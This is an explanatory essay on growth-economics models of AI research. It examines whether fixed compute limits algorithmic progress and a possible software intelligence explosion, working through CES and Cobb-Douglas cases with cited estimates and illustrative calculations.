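# Compute and algorithmic progress as limits on each other in AI research

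## The two inputs of AI research and the loop between them

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) turns two inputs into better software: computing power and thinking. A researcher has an idea for training a language model more efficiently and tests it on a few hundred chips. If it works, the next model needs less computing power for the same result. AI systems now do some of the thinking, so the old conjecture that AI would keep speeding up its own improvement has become a practical question. AI systems can multiply the thinking that goes into research, but if every idea still needs a test that uses a lot of computing power, much more thinking may bring only a little more progress. Economists and AI researchers disagree sharply about how much computing power limits progress, though most of them use the same small mathematical model.

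The conjecture dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that certainty because improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the process may run short of something other than intelligence. To see when either would happen, we need to treat the inputs and the output of research as separate quantities.

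### Compute, cognitive labour and algorithmic efficiency

Compute is computing power, which can be measured in arithmetic operations. AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model for release, a long calculation in which a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Research compute (K) goes into experiments, in which a laboratory trains trial models to find out whether an idea works. Inference compute runs a finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter.

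Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. They found no data on spending for inference compute used in research, but it may be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

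The second input is cognitive labour (L), the thinking that research requires. It includes choosing which ideas to test, writing the code to test them, and guessing why a result was disappointing. People can do this work, and AI systems increasingly can too.

The two inputs produce algorithmic efficiency (A), a measure of how little compute is needed to reach a given capability. When the compute needed for a given result halves, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A in 2026 is 700 times its 2019 value. A fuller measure would also count what models can do beyond predicting text, and would allow for algorithms that save more compute in large training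 runs than in small ones.

A company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can do with the same hardware what previously took twice as much. Researchers call the product of algorithmic efficiency and the amount of hardware "effective compute".

### The research equation

The equation that links these quantities comes from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that many models of the time made growth depend on the sheer scale of research, which did not fit the record of the industrialised economies, and proposed a modified version that did. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI as follows:

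Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The dot over the A on the left stands for change over time, so Ȧ is the absolute pace of improvement. If A is 100 and gains 10 in a year, Ȧ is 10 and the percentage growth rate, Ȧ divided by A, is 10%. On the right, F is research effort, the amount of research that compute and labour produce together, and θ is a constant that converts effort into progress.

The exponent φ captures how past progress affects further progress. At φ = 1, doubling A doubles the absolute pace, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. At φ = 0.5, quadrupling A only doubles the absolute pace, so the percentage rate halves. At φ = 0, the same effort adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1, in the sense that each further 10% takes more effort than the last. Above 1, they would get easier to find.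 Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors that estimate φ to be well below 1, so steady growth in those industries has required ever more research effort.

The exponent λ sets the penalty for working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers working at once rarely doubles progress, because some duplicate each other's work and all spend time on coordination. There is no penalty when λ = 1, but when λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses economists' nicknames for this crowding effect, "stepping on toes", and for the exhaustion of easy ideas, "fishing out".

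Both exponents go into a single number, the returns to research (r). Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. Suppose φ is below 1. As A grows, the first factor drags the growth rate down, and only growth in F can hold it up. The two forces cancel when (1−φ) times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of F. Hence

r = λ / (1−φ) = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of F

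along a path of steady growth. Put differently, r is the percentage by which A eventually rises after a lasting 1% rise in research effort. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, r is 0.5, and a laboratory that doubles its effort for good ends up with an A about 41% higher than it would otherwise have had. For the productivity of the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a published estimate of about 0.32; for AI software the estimates run higher and disagree with one another.

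(The letters vary from paper to paper, which causes a fair amount of confusion. The φ of Erdil and Besiroglu corresponds to 1−φ here, so their returns are λ/φ. Ord uses r for an exponent on A, and Cunningham and colleagues write K for inference compute.)

### How automation closes the loop

As long as people do all the thinking, the equation describes a one-way street. Better algorithms do not hire more researchers, at least not directly. Once an AI system can do a researcher's work as well as a person can, they do something very like it. Let c be the compute that one AI researcher needs at the starting level of efficiency, where A = 1, and K_inf the inference compute available for research. The number of AI researchers is then

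L = A · K_inf / c

A company that can run 1,000 AI researchers on its inference chips can run 2,000 on the same chips after A doubles, and those 2,000 work on raising A further. Whitfill and Wu add the number of human researchers, H, to the number of AI researchers, but humans soon make up a negligible share of the total if A grows while H stays constant.

Erdil and Besiroglu explain why this has such a large effect by looking at the whole economy. Higher output can pay for more machines and more research, but it cannot quickly increase the population, which has therefore limited growth. AI workers remove that limit because investment can multiply them like any other equipment. The effect is even stronger in the research loop, where better algorithms can expand the AI workforce without new chips. Whitfill and Wu analyse the case in which the stock of compute stays fixed and only the algorithms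 improve. Several authors call an acceleration under those conditions a "software intelligence explosion".

The formula for L makes some generous assumptions. It treats AI researchers as perfect substitutes for human ones, able to do every part of the job. It also uses a single A for the efficiency of training a model and the efficiency of running it, although the two can diverge; in an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues split them into two sectors, each with its own loop. The formula is too conservative in another respect, because a higher A adds AI researchers but doesn't make them smarter. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence.

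### When growth accelerates

Acceleration in this literature means a rising percentage growth rate, not just a high one. Under Cunningham and colleagues' test, growth accelerates if a 1% rise in A raises the absolute pace of improvement, Ȧ, by more than 1%, holding fixed whatever comes from outside the loop, such as the stock of chips and the number of human researchers.

In the earlier example, A is 100 and gains 10 a year. Now say A rises by 1%, to 101. If the yearly gain then rises by 2%, to 10.2, the growth rate goes up from 10% to 10.1%, and another 1% rise in A will raise it again. If the gain rises by only 0.5%, to 10.05, the growth rate falls to 9.95%. If the gain rises by exactly 1%, to 10.1, the growth rate stays at 10%.

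This test measures an elasticity, the percentage change in Ȧ for a 1% change in A. The elasticity has two parts. The direct part, φ, measures how much existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. The other part comes from the loop, in which better algorithms lead to more capable or more numerous AI researchers, who then improve algorithms faster. The loop's strength is the product of the responses at each step, so a weak response at any step weakens the whole loop. The test is whether the two parts add up to more than 1.

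The simplest example leaves out research compute. If thinking were the only input, F would equal L, which grows in proportion to A, and Ȧ would be proportional to A^(φ+λ). The test would then be φ + λ > 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as r > 1. The argument about compute starts from this baseline because the test is harder to pass when research also needs experiments.

Depending on the result, A can follow four quite different courses:

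| Course | What happens | Example, with A starting at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzling | The percentage growth rate falls | 100, 110, 120, 130: growth of 10%, then 9.1%, then 8.3% |
| Steady exponential growth | The rate stays the same | 100, 110, 121, 133: growth of 10% each time |
| Acceleration without a singularity | The rate rises, but A is finite at every date | 100, 110, 132, 172: growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% |
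| Finite-time singularity | A passes every finite level before a certain date | 200 after 2 years, 400 after 3, 800 after 3½, and so on towards year 4 |

The last row follows a toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI systems that do research double the speed of computers, then run on the faster computers and need only half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on, so the total time approaches four years as the number of doublings grows.

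Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A would actually become infinite, and he treats the singularity as a sign that the model must stop fitting at some earlier point. But he argues that the usual equations produce a singularity too easily. When Ȧ is proportional to a fixed power of A, every power above 1 leads to a singularity, so the case in the third row of the table cannot occur. With a slightly different function, Ȧ = A · log A, growth passes the acceleration test at every level of A above 1 but never reaches infinity.

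Ord's second argument is that, in practice, improvement comes in rounds that take time. In each round, a person or an AI system has to design a change, train a model with it and put the model to work. If a round always takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. Ord concludes that acceleration without a singularity is the default case. This seems right for any process that includes training runs, so a growth rate of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be good evidence of acceleration but poor evidence of a singularity.

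The elasticities can fall as A rises, so a process that passes the test today may fail it later, and its acceleration would then be temporary. Progress can also be very fast without passing the test. Ord notes that if automation made research run ten times as quickly and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, but the shape of the curve would stay the same.

### How compute and labour combine

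So far F has been a black box with two inputs. To open it one needs a rule for how much research comes out of any mixture of compute and labour, and the usual choice is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

F(K, L) = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Doubling both inputs doubles F. The effect of increasing only one depends mostly on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. At σ = 0, the ratio stays fixed because neither input can replace the other. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

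The exponent ρ carries the same information in the form that the algebra needs. It is negative for complements (σ = 0.5 gives ρ = −1) and positive for substitutes (σ = 2 gives ρ = 0.5). On the border, at σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula as written breaks down, but as σ approaches 1 it turns into the Cobb-Douglas function:

F(K, L) = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

The remaining parameter, γ, is the compute weight, a number between 0 and 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, 1% more research compute raises research effort by γ%. In other cases, a higher γ still gives compute more weight, but the percentage increase in effort also depends on how much of each input the laboratory already has.

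If research starts with one unit of each input and γ = 0.5, doubling labour while holding compute fixed raises research effort by 33% when σ is 0.5, 41% when σ is 1 and 46% when σ is 2. The gains are similar because the ratio of labour to compute has only doubled. They diverge as that ratio grows, and when the inputs are complements (σ below 1), the gain approaches a limit.

Economists had used functions of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treated AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation, and asked what happens when it automates the production of ideas as well as goods. In their model of goods production, a negative ρ gives a "weak link" function, in which the tasks that improve slowly hold back total output however much the others improve. Growth may therefore depend on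 "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and they found that this can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

AI research can be limited by a shortage of either compute or ideas. A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers and chips for forty experiments a week will soon have a queue of untested proposals, and adding researchers mostly lengthens the queue. The debate focuses on this shortage of compute because automation makes research labour abundant first. A shortage of ideas is just as possible. A company that triples its chips but has no new ideas worth testing will spend the extra compute on repeating familiar experiments with finer settings. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of this for the period before full automation. If AI systems can write the code but lack the taste to choose a promising direction, human judgement stays scarce, and each additional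 chip that runs AI coders is worth less than the one before.

A lack of compute may also limit progress after an algorithm has been discovered, because some algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of its algorithm, and T is its training compute. When A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 20 leaves capability at 100, because there is too little training compute to use the better algorithm. Raising both to 20 increases capability to 400.

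## How a fixed stock of compute would cap progress

A laboratory that gained a million AI researchers but no new chips could speed up its research only to a limit, because every promising idea would still need to be tested. The added researchers would write experiments faster, drop hopeless ideas sooner and leave fewer chips idle. But once the chips were running well-chosen experiments around the clock, a second million researchers would add very little.

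According to the compute objection, progress would slow from that higher pace because each gain takes more experiments as ideas get harder to find. Tom Davidson sets out this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks a software-only acceleration is plausible but calls compute the best objection to it.

Shortly before, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had made the same objection in economists' terms in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Earlier work at Epoch had found a software-only singularity about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. Erdil and Barnett thought that research also needs data from experiments, and that effort and experiments are complements to some degree. They pointed out that, among software fields, AI had the fastest growth in experimental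 compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That pattern suggests that experiments matter but, as they admitted, it can't show how well effort could replace them.

They also observed that programmers had already automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without any explosion of scientific progress. This is weaker evidence because it concerns how the tasks within research fit together, not experiments, and because it describes the tools of early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, so the comparison might give a different result now.

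Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed one from American manufacturing, 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They wrote that at this value, a software-only singularity would fizzle out after "less than an order of magnitude" of improvement, meaning less than a tenfold rise in A. They showed no calculation, and Davidson wasn't sure where the figure came from. We can check the claim with the CES function by finding the upper limit on research effort and then the point at which acceleration ends.

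### The ceiling on research effort

Hold research compute K fixed and let cognitive labour L grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ gets smaller as L gets larger (at ρ = −1 it is simply 1/L). The labour term in the CES function therefore shrinks to nothing and only the compute term remains:

F → [γ · K^ρ]^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ) · K

If we choose units so that K and L both start at 1, research effort also starts at 1 and can never exceed γ^(1/ρ). For γ = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the limit is 0.5^(−1), or 2, so an unlimited supply of researchers, however brilliant, would at most double research effort.

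Davidson calculates this ceiling for a range of values of ρ, with γ = 0.5. The last column below shows his results, and the other columns apply the same formula to finite amounts of labour.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | about 6 |
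| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |

The choice of ρ has little effect at first but a large one as labour keeps growing. Ten times the labour gives between 2.4 and 3 times the effort for every ρ from −0.4 to −0.1, but the ceilings for those values differ by a factor of about 180. Davidson's understanding was that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100 times the original effort.

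Davidson interprets the ceilings as maximum speeds, so at ρ = −0.2 software could improve at most about 30 times as fast as today. This assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, which is true only if λ = 1. If parallel work is wasteful and λ = 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only 5.7 times as fast. The maximum speed also applies only at today's level of A. A laboratory at the ceiling keeps improving its algorithms, but each percentage gain takes longer than the last. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, A would eventually grow with the square of elapsed time, quadrupling whenever the elapsed time doubled.

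The ceiling is proportional to K, so a company can raise it by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. This is an obvious step once researchers are abundant, but it is limited by the number of chips left to move. A company that already uses half its research chips for experiments can at most double its ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu conclude that when σ is below 1 and the stock of compute stays fixed, research effort has an upper limit, so the growth rate can keep rising indefinitely only if φ is above 1. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant team of human researchers would then have been enough to set off an explosion. For complements, the practical question is therefore how long an acceleration lasts.

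Human labour can impose a similar ceiling while automation is incomplete. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI systems can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research effort above (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers would achieve alone. Here σ measures how well one task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The limit is then about 6 times the human level when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. Unlike the compute ceiling, this one rises as AI systems learn more tasks.

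Tadepalli's simulations produce a software-only acceleration in 49% of cases. But the model leaves out the possibility of a shortage of compute for experiments, so the 49% is best read as the chance of an acceleration if that compute never runs short.

### When acceleration ends

The growth rate stops rising long before research effort gets near its ceiling. The percentage growth rate of A is θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. When AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, L rises in proportion to A, so everything depends on how much F rises when L rises by 1%. Call that percentage s, labour's share of the marginal contribution. For the CES function it is

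s = (1−γ) · L^ρ / [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]

A 1% rise in A then has two effects on the growth rate. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers it by (1−φ)%, and there is 1% more labour, which raises it by λ · s%. Growth accelerates as long as λ · s is greater than 1−φ. Since r = λ/(1−φ), this is the same as

s > 1/r

Labour's share has to stay above 50% if r is 2, and above 80% if r is 1.25. When the inputs are complements, this share falls towards zero as labour becomes abundant, so it must eventually drop below the threshold.

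Cunningham and colleagues give a more general form of the rule, in which growth accelerates if the product of three factors is above 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. The version here assumes that 1% more A means exactly 1% more labour, so the last two factors multiply to s. Cunningham and colleagues also show that if a laboratory minimises its costs, an input's share of research spending equals its share of the marginal contribution, so in principle one could measure s from the laboratory's accounts.

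The following example is a fresh calculation with illustrative values, not an estimate from the literature. Let γ = 0.3 and r = 2, with K = L = 1 at the start. Labour's share begins at 0.7, comfortably above the required 0.5, so growth accelerates. It stops accelerating when the share has fallen to 0.5, which happens when the labour term and the compute term are equal:

0.7 · L^ρ = 0.3, so L = (7/3)^(−1/ρ)

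At ρ = −0.4 the exponent is 2.5 and L is 8.3. Because L and A rise together, A has also risen about 8-fold. The table gives the same calculation for weaker complements.

| ρ | Rise in A when acceleration ends | Research effort at that point | Ceiling on effort | Growth rate at its peak, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 8-fold | 3.6 times the start | 20 times | 1.2 times the start |
| −0.2 | 69-fold | 13 times | 410 times | 1.5 times |
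| −0.1 | 4,800-fold | 165 times | 169,000 times | 2.4 times |

At ρ = −0.4, growth stops accelerating when research effort is less than a fifth of its ceiling, and at ρ = −0.1, when it is a thousandth of its ceiling. Anyone who looks only at the ceiling will therefore overestimate how long growth keeps accelerating. The acceleration is also fairly gentle. Even in the last row, where A rises 4,800-fold before the turning point, the growth rate only slightly more than doubles.

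The decline afterwards is just as gradual. At ρ = −0.4 the growth rate falls back to its starting value only after A has risen 69-fold, and at ρ = −0.2 only after A has risen 4,800-fold.

The example starts with just enough AI labour to match the human staff. A company might instead be able to run ten times that much on the first day. At ρ = −0.4, it would then already be past the turning point at the start. Research effort would jump nearly fourfold, and the growth rate would only fall from there. Observers might well call the sudden burst of progress an explosion, though by the definition used here progress would not be accelerating.

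At ρ = −0.4, the "less than an order of magnitude" in Epoch AI's post is about right. With σ at exactly 0.7, A rises about 7-fold. But the result depends heavily on r and γ. With ρ = −0.4 and γ = 0.3, acceleration ends after A has risen by about half if r = 1.5, but only after a 47-fold rise if r = 3. If r = 2 and γ = 0.5, labour's share starts at exactly one half and acceleration never begins. The manufacturing elasticity alone therefore doesn't establish Epoch AI's claim, which also requires an r of about 2 or less, or a larger role for compute.

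### Whether the implied top speeds are too low

Davidson uses his view of the top speed of progress to set a lower bound on ρ. He finds a top speed below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times doubtful. With γ = 0.5, a top speed of at least 10 times today's pace requires ρ to be −0.3 or higher, and one of at least 30 times requires ρ to be −0.2 or higher. Nearly all the economic estimates of ρ he knows of would then be too low for AI research.

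His view of the top speed draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, tune every layer of the software and start from much better ideas. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so he expects estimates from manufacturing to overstate the bottleneck.

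The argument is reasonable, but it relies on γ and on intuitions about a situation nobody has been in. With γ = 0.3, a top speed of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.52, and a top speed of 30 to −0.35. So one can agree with Davidson that progress could become ten times faster and still accept ρ = −0.4, the value at which acceleration ended after an 8-fold rise.

Davidson also distrusts the CES function when it is extrapolated this far. In the studies behind the estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies by only about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change the ratio of labour to compute by several orders of magnitude. Within a twofold range, different values of ρ give nearly the same results. With γ = 0.5, doubling labour raises effort by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 41% at ρ = −0.1. Few studies could detect a difference that small, even though the two values imply ceilings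 of 6 and 1,024 times the initial effort.

This uncertainty doesn't favour either side, because the limit could also arrive sooner than the CES function predicts. If every useful test needs some minimum amount of compute, a fixed stock of chips allows only a limited number of tests a year, whatever function describes the rest of the process. Researchers could then speed up progress only by learning more from each test or by reducing the compute each test needs.

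Davidson also objects that the economic estimates compare more workers with fewer workers, while AI systems would also become smarter and think faster. He expects compute to limit those gains less than it limits gains from greater numbers. But in the CES function, a genius who does the work of a thousand people counts as a thousand units of L, and the ceiling stays the same. Intelligence raises the ceiling only if it makes each unit of compute more productive, perhaps through better experimental design. That may well happen, but showing it would require separate evidence about experiments.

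Finally, Davidson questions whether research needs large experiments. The CES function with a negative ρ describes progress limited by its scarcest input, but there may be several routes to better AI. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, build better scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work), or use today's models to produce training data for the next ones. The compute objection succeeds only if all of these routes run short of compute, since a laboratory would choose the least restricted one.

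Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a route can stop yielding gains. Suppose two processes each account for half of a system's compute use, and AI researchers can improve only one of them without large experiments. If they cut that process's compute use to zero, the total falls by half and A doubles, and further progress depends entirely on the other process. Some routes also have a low natural limit. If the programs that carry out the basic calculations on a chip already run at 50% of the theoretical maximum speed, improving them can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short acceleration a "growth spurt". Several routes that don't need large experiments could produce several spurts, so Davidson's point does weaken the objection, but each route has to yield a large gain for the total to reach many orders of magnitude.

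### Which input is scarce today

All the ceilings in Davidson's table start from K = L = 1 and γ = 0.5, which assumes that extra compute and extra labour are equally valuable today. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that the ceilings depend mostly on this assumption. He imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, a person of average ability who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. Using the same formula with ρ = −0.4, this person could conclude that billions of superintelligent assistants would make progress only a few times faster. Yet the actual field, staffed by ordinary people, obviously moves far more than a few times faster than that researcher would.

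The lone-researcher example uses the wrong ceiling. From any starting point, research effort can rise by at most a factor of k^(1/ρ), where k is compute's share of the marginal contribution at that point (1 minus labour's share, s). This share equals γ only when K = L. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 1.3 when k is 0.9, about 6 when k is 0.5, and 316 when k is 0.1. The lone researcher has more chips than he could ever use, so his k is tiny and his ceiling is very high. If a company with 1,000 researchers has a k of 0.5 today, he supplies one ten-thousandth of its labour, and his ceiling is a speed-up of about 10,000-fold.

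So the CES function can accommodate the lone researcher, but calculating a top speed from it requires knowing k. Davidson answers that neither input is a hard bottleneck at present. AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either would evidently help. He therefore regards equal shares as roughly right. His evidence rules out extreme values of k, but it can't distinguish 0.3 from 0.7, which give ceilings of 20 and 2.4 at ρ = −0.4.

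Greenblatt also objects on historical grounds. He roughly estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew by only three or four. If compute and labour were strong complements, such a large change in their ratio should have made one of them nearly worthless at one end of the period.

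If k is 0.5 now and ρ is −0.4, then k was between 0.97 and 0.99 in 2012, and doubling the number of researchers then would have raised research effort by only a percent or two. That is hard to believe. If ρ is −0.1 instead, k was about 0.75 in 2012, which seems much more reasonable.

Davidson accepts that this counts against the simple model and treats it as a further reason to put ρ above −0.2. He thinks it is weaker evidence if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those that use a sizeable fraction of the compute in the largest current training run. Training runs have grown along with the stock of chips, so the number of such experiments a laboratory can run has changed much less than its compute. In that version of the model, the balance between the inputs hasn't changed much since 2012, so the historical record doesn't rule out that they are strong complements.

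### Accepting a low top speed

A sceptic can also accept the ceilings and hold that progress couldn't go much more than about six times faster on today's chips. Davidson considers this position viable and thinks it deserves more work. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* leans towards it, rejecting the software-only singularity mostly because of bottlenecks in experimental compute and real-world data. The position is more plausible if many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, since extra researchers can't shorten a training run that has already started.

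The main objection to this position is Greenblatt's symmetry argument. It starts from a hypothetical company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff all think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt expects such a company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, a company whose staff were all as good as the best and thought ten times faster should progress faster by a similar factor, unless the benefits of better researchers happen to run out at about the level of today's researchers. A sceptic can reply that extra thinking helps only until the experiments are well chosen, and that today's laboratories are already close to that point. This is possible, but it would be something of a coincidence.

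Even a low ceiling on research effort would allow rapid progress. Suppose that A is growing at a rate that, if sustained, would triple it in a year, and that λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 (so r = 2). If research effort jumped to six times its present level and stayed there, A would rise about 18-fold in the first year, compared with 2.4-fold at the present level of effort. If effort instead jumped to 32 times its present level, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2, A would rise about 350-fold in the first year.

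Davidson's own definition of a software intelligence explosion requires much more, a rise in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. Taking compute bottlenecks into account, he puts the chance of this at 10% to 40%, and he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Under the previous paragraph's assumptions, a 100,000-fold rise in one year would require about 570 times the present research effort. With γ = 0.5, the ceiling is that high only if ρ is above about −0.11, so roughly half the range he considers most likely would rule out such an explosion unless experiments also came to need less compute.

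## The Cobb-Douglas limit

The range Davidson thinks most likely for ρ ends at zero, where σ is 1 and the CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. At that point research effort has no ceiling, so the simplest version of the compute objection no longer applies. But a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips still gets less from each additional AI researcher than from the one before, and this can be enough to prevent an acceleration.

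### How the ceiling disappears

We can't put ρ = 0 into the CES function directly, because the function contains 1/ρ. Taking logarithms shows what it approaches:

ln F = (1/ρ) · ln[γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]

K^ρ is the same as e^(ρ · ln K), which for ρ near zero is approximately 1 + ρ · ln K. The same goes for L^ρ. Since the two weights add up to 1, the bracket becomes approximately

1 + ρ · [γ · ln K + (1−γ) · ln L]

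When x is small, the logarithm of 1 + x is approximately x. The logarithm of the whole expression is therefore approximately ρ times the inner bracket, and dividing by ρ leaves

ln F → γ · ln K + (1−γ) · ln L, so F → K^γ · L^(1−γ)

The errors in these approximations are proportional to ρ², so even after division by ρ they vanish as ρ approaches 0. With γ = 0.5, one unit of research compute and 100 units of labour, research effort is 7.7 at ρ = −0.1, 9.7 at ρ = −0.01 and 10 in the Cobb-Douglas case.

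As ρ approaches 0 from below, the ceiling on research effort, γ^(1/ρ) · K, grows without limit. With γ = 0.5, it is 1,024 times the initial effort at ρ = −0.1 and about 10^30 times at ρ = −0.01. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, so a laboratory with enough labour can reach any level of research effort without more chips. Each doubling of effort takes 2.7 times the labour if γ is 0.3, four times if γ is 0.5 and 5.7 times if γ is 0.6.

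Taken literally, the Cobb-Douglas function with γ = 0.5 implies that a laboratory left with a millionth of its research compute could keep up its pace by doing a million times as much thinking. Few people would believe that, which is one reason to treat it as an approximation over some range.

Economists use the same function for other inputs that slow growth without stopping it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which machines can do all the work but the supply of land is fixed. If land were a complement to everything else, it would eventually halt growth. They instead give it a Cobb-Douglas weight of 5%, as a compromise between a hard limit on growth and no effect at all. Since the stock of machines grows as fast as output, output then grows at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times if capital's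 share is a third, roughly today's value. The fixed supply of land keeps growth from accelerating, but steady growth is still more than ten times as fast as before automation.

### The condition for acceleration

Compute in AI research has a much larger weight than 5% on most accounts, so its drag is more serious. To find out how serious, put the Cobb-Douglas function into the research equation:

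Ȧ = θ · A^φ · [K^γ · L^(1−γ)]^λ

After full automation, L = A · K_inf / c. Both stocks of compute stay fixed, so labour rises only through A, and everything else goes into a constant:

Ȧ = constant · A^(φ + (1−γ)λ)

Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1, so the condition, as Whitfill and Wu give it, is

φ + (1−γ)λ > 1

For φ below 1, we can subtract φ from both sides and divide by 1−φ to get

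(1−γ) · r > 1

This is the stopping rule for complements, s > 1/r, except that in the Cobb-Douglas case labour's share of the marginal contribution, s, stays at 1−γ however abundant labour becomes. As long as r and γ stay the same, progress therefore either accelerates from the start and is never stopped by a shortage of compute, or never accelerates. The size of the fixed compute stock doesn't affect this test, because doubling the number of chips makes progress faster from the first day but doesn't change the exponent on A.

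If r is 2 and the compute weight is 0.3, the product is (1 − 0.3) × 2 = 1.4 and growth accelerates. With a compute weight of 0.6, the product is 0.8 and growth slows. Growth accelerates only if the compute weight is below 1 − 1/r. This threshold is 0.2 for r = 1.25, 1/3 for r = 1.5, 1/2 for r = 2 and 2/3 for r = 3. If r is 1 or less, growth does not accelerate at any compute weight.

Passing the test is a poor guide to how dramatic the acceleration is. The next table is an illustrative calculation with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, so r = 2. In every row, A starts at a growth rate that would triple it in a year.

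| Compute weight γ | (1−γ)r | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Years until A has risen 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | +41% | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | +15% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | none | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −7% | 9.1 |

With a compute weight of 0.3, progress still accelerates in theory, but a thousandfold gain takes nearly twice as long. A laboratory just below the threshold and one just above it would make almost identical progress for a long time.

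Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives numerical values for this version of the model. It holds compute for experiments constant and uses median values that correspond to γ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75. Then r is 2.4 and the product (1−γ)r is 1.2, slightly above the threshold. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ−(1−γ)λ) times as long as the one before. At these medians the factor is 2^(−0.05), so each doubling takes about 3% less time, and A has to double 20 times, a millionfold gain, before progress is twice as fast. If the product were 2.5, with the same penalty for parallel work, the speed of progress would double roughly every five doublings of A.

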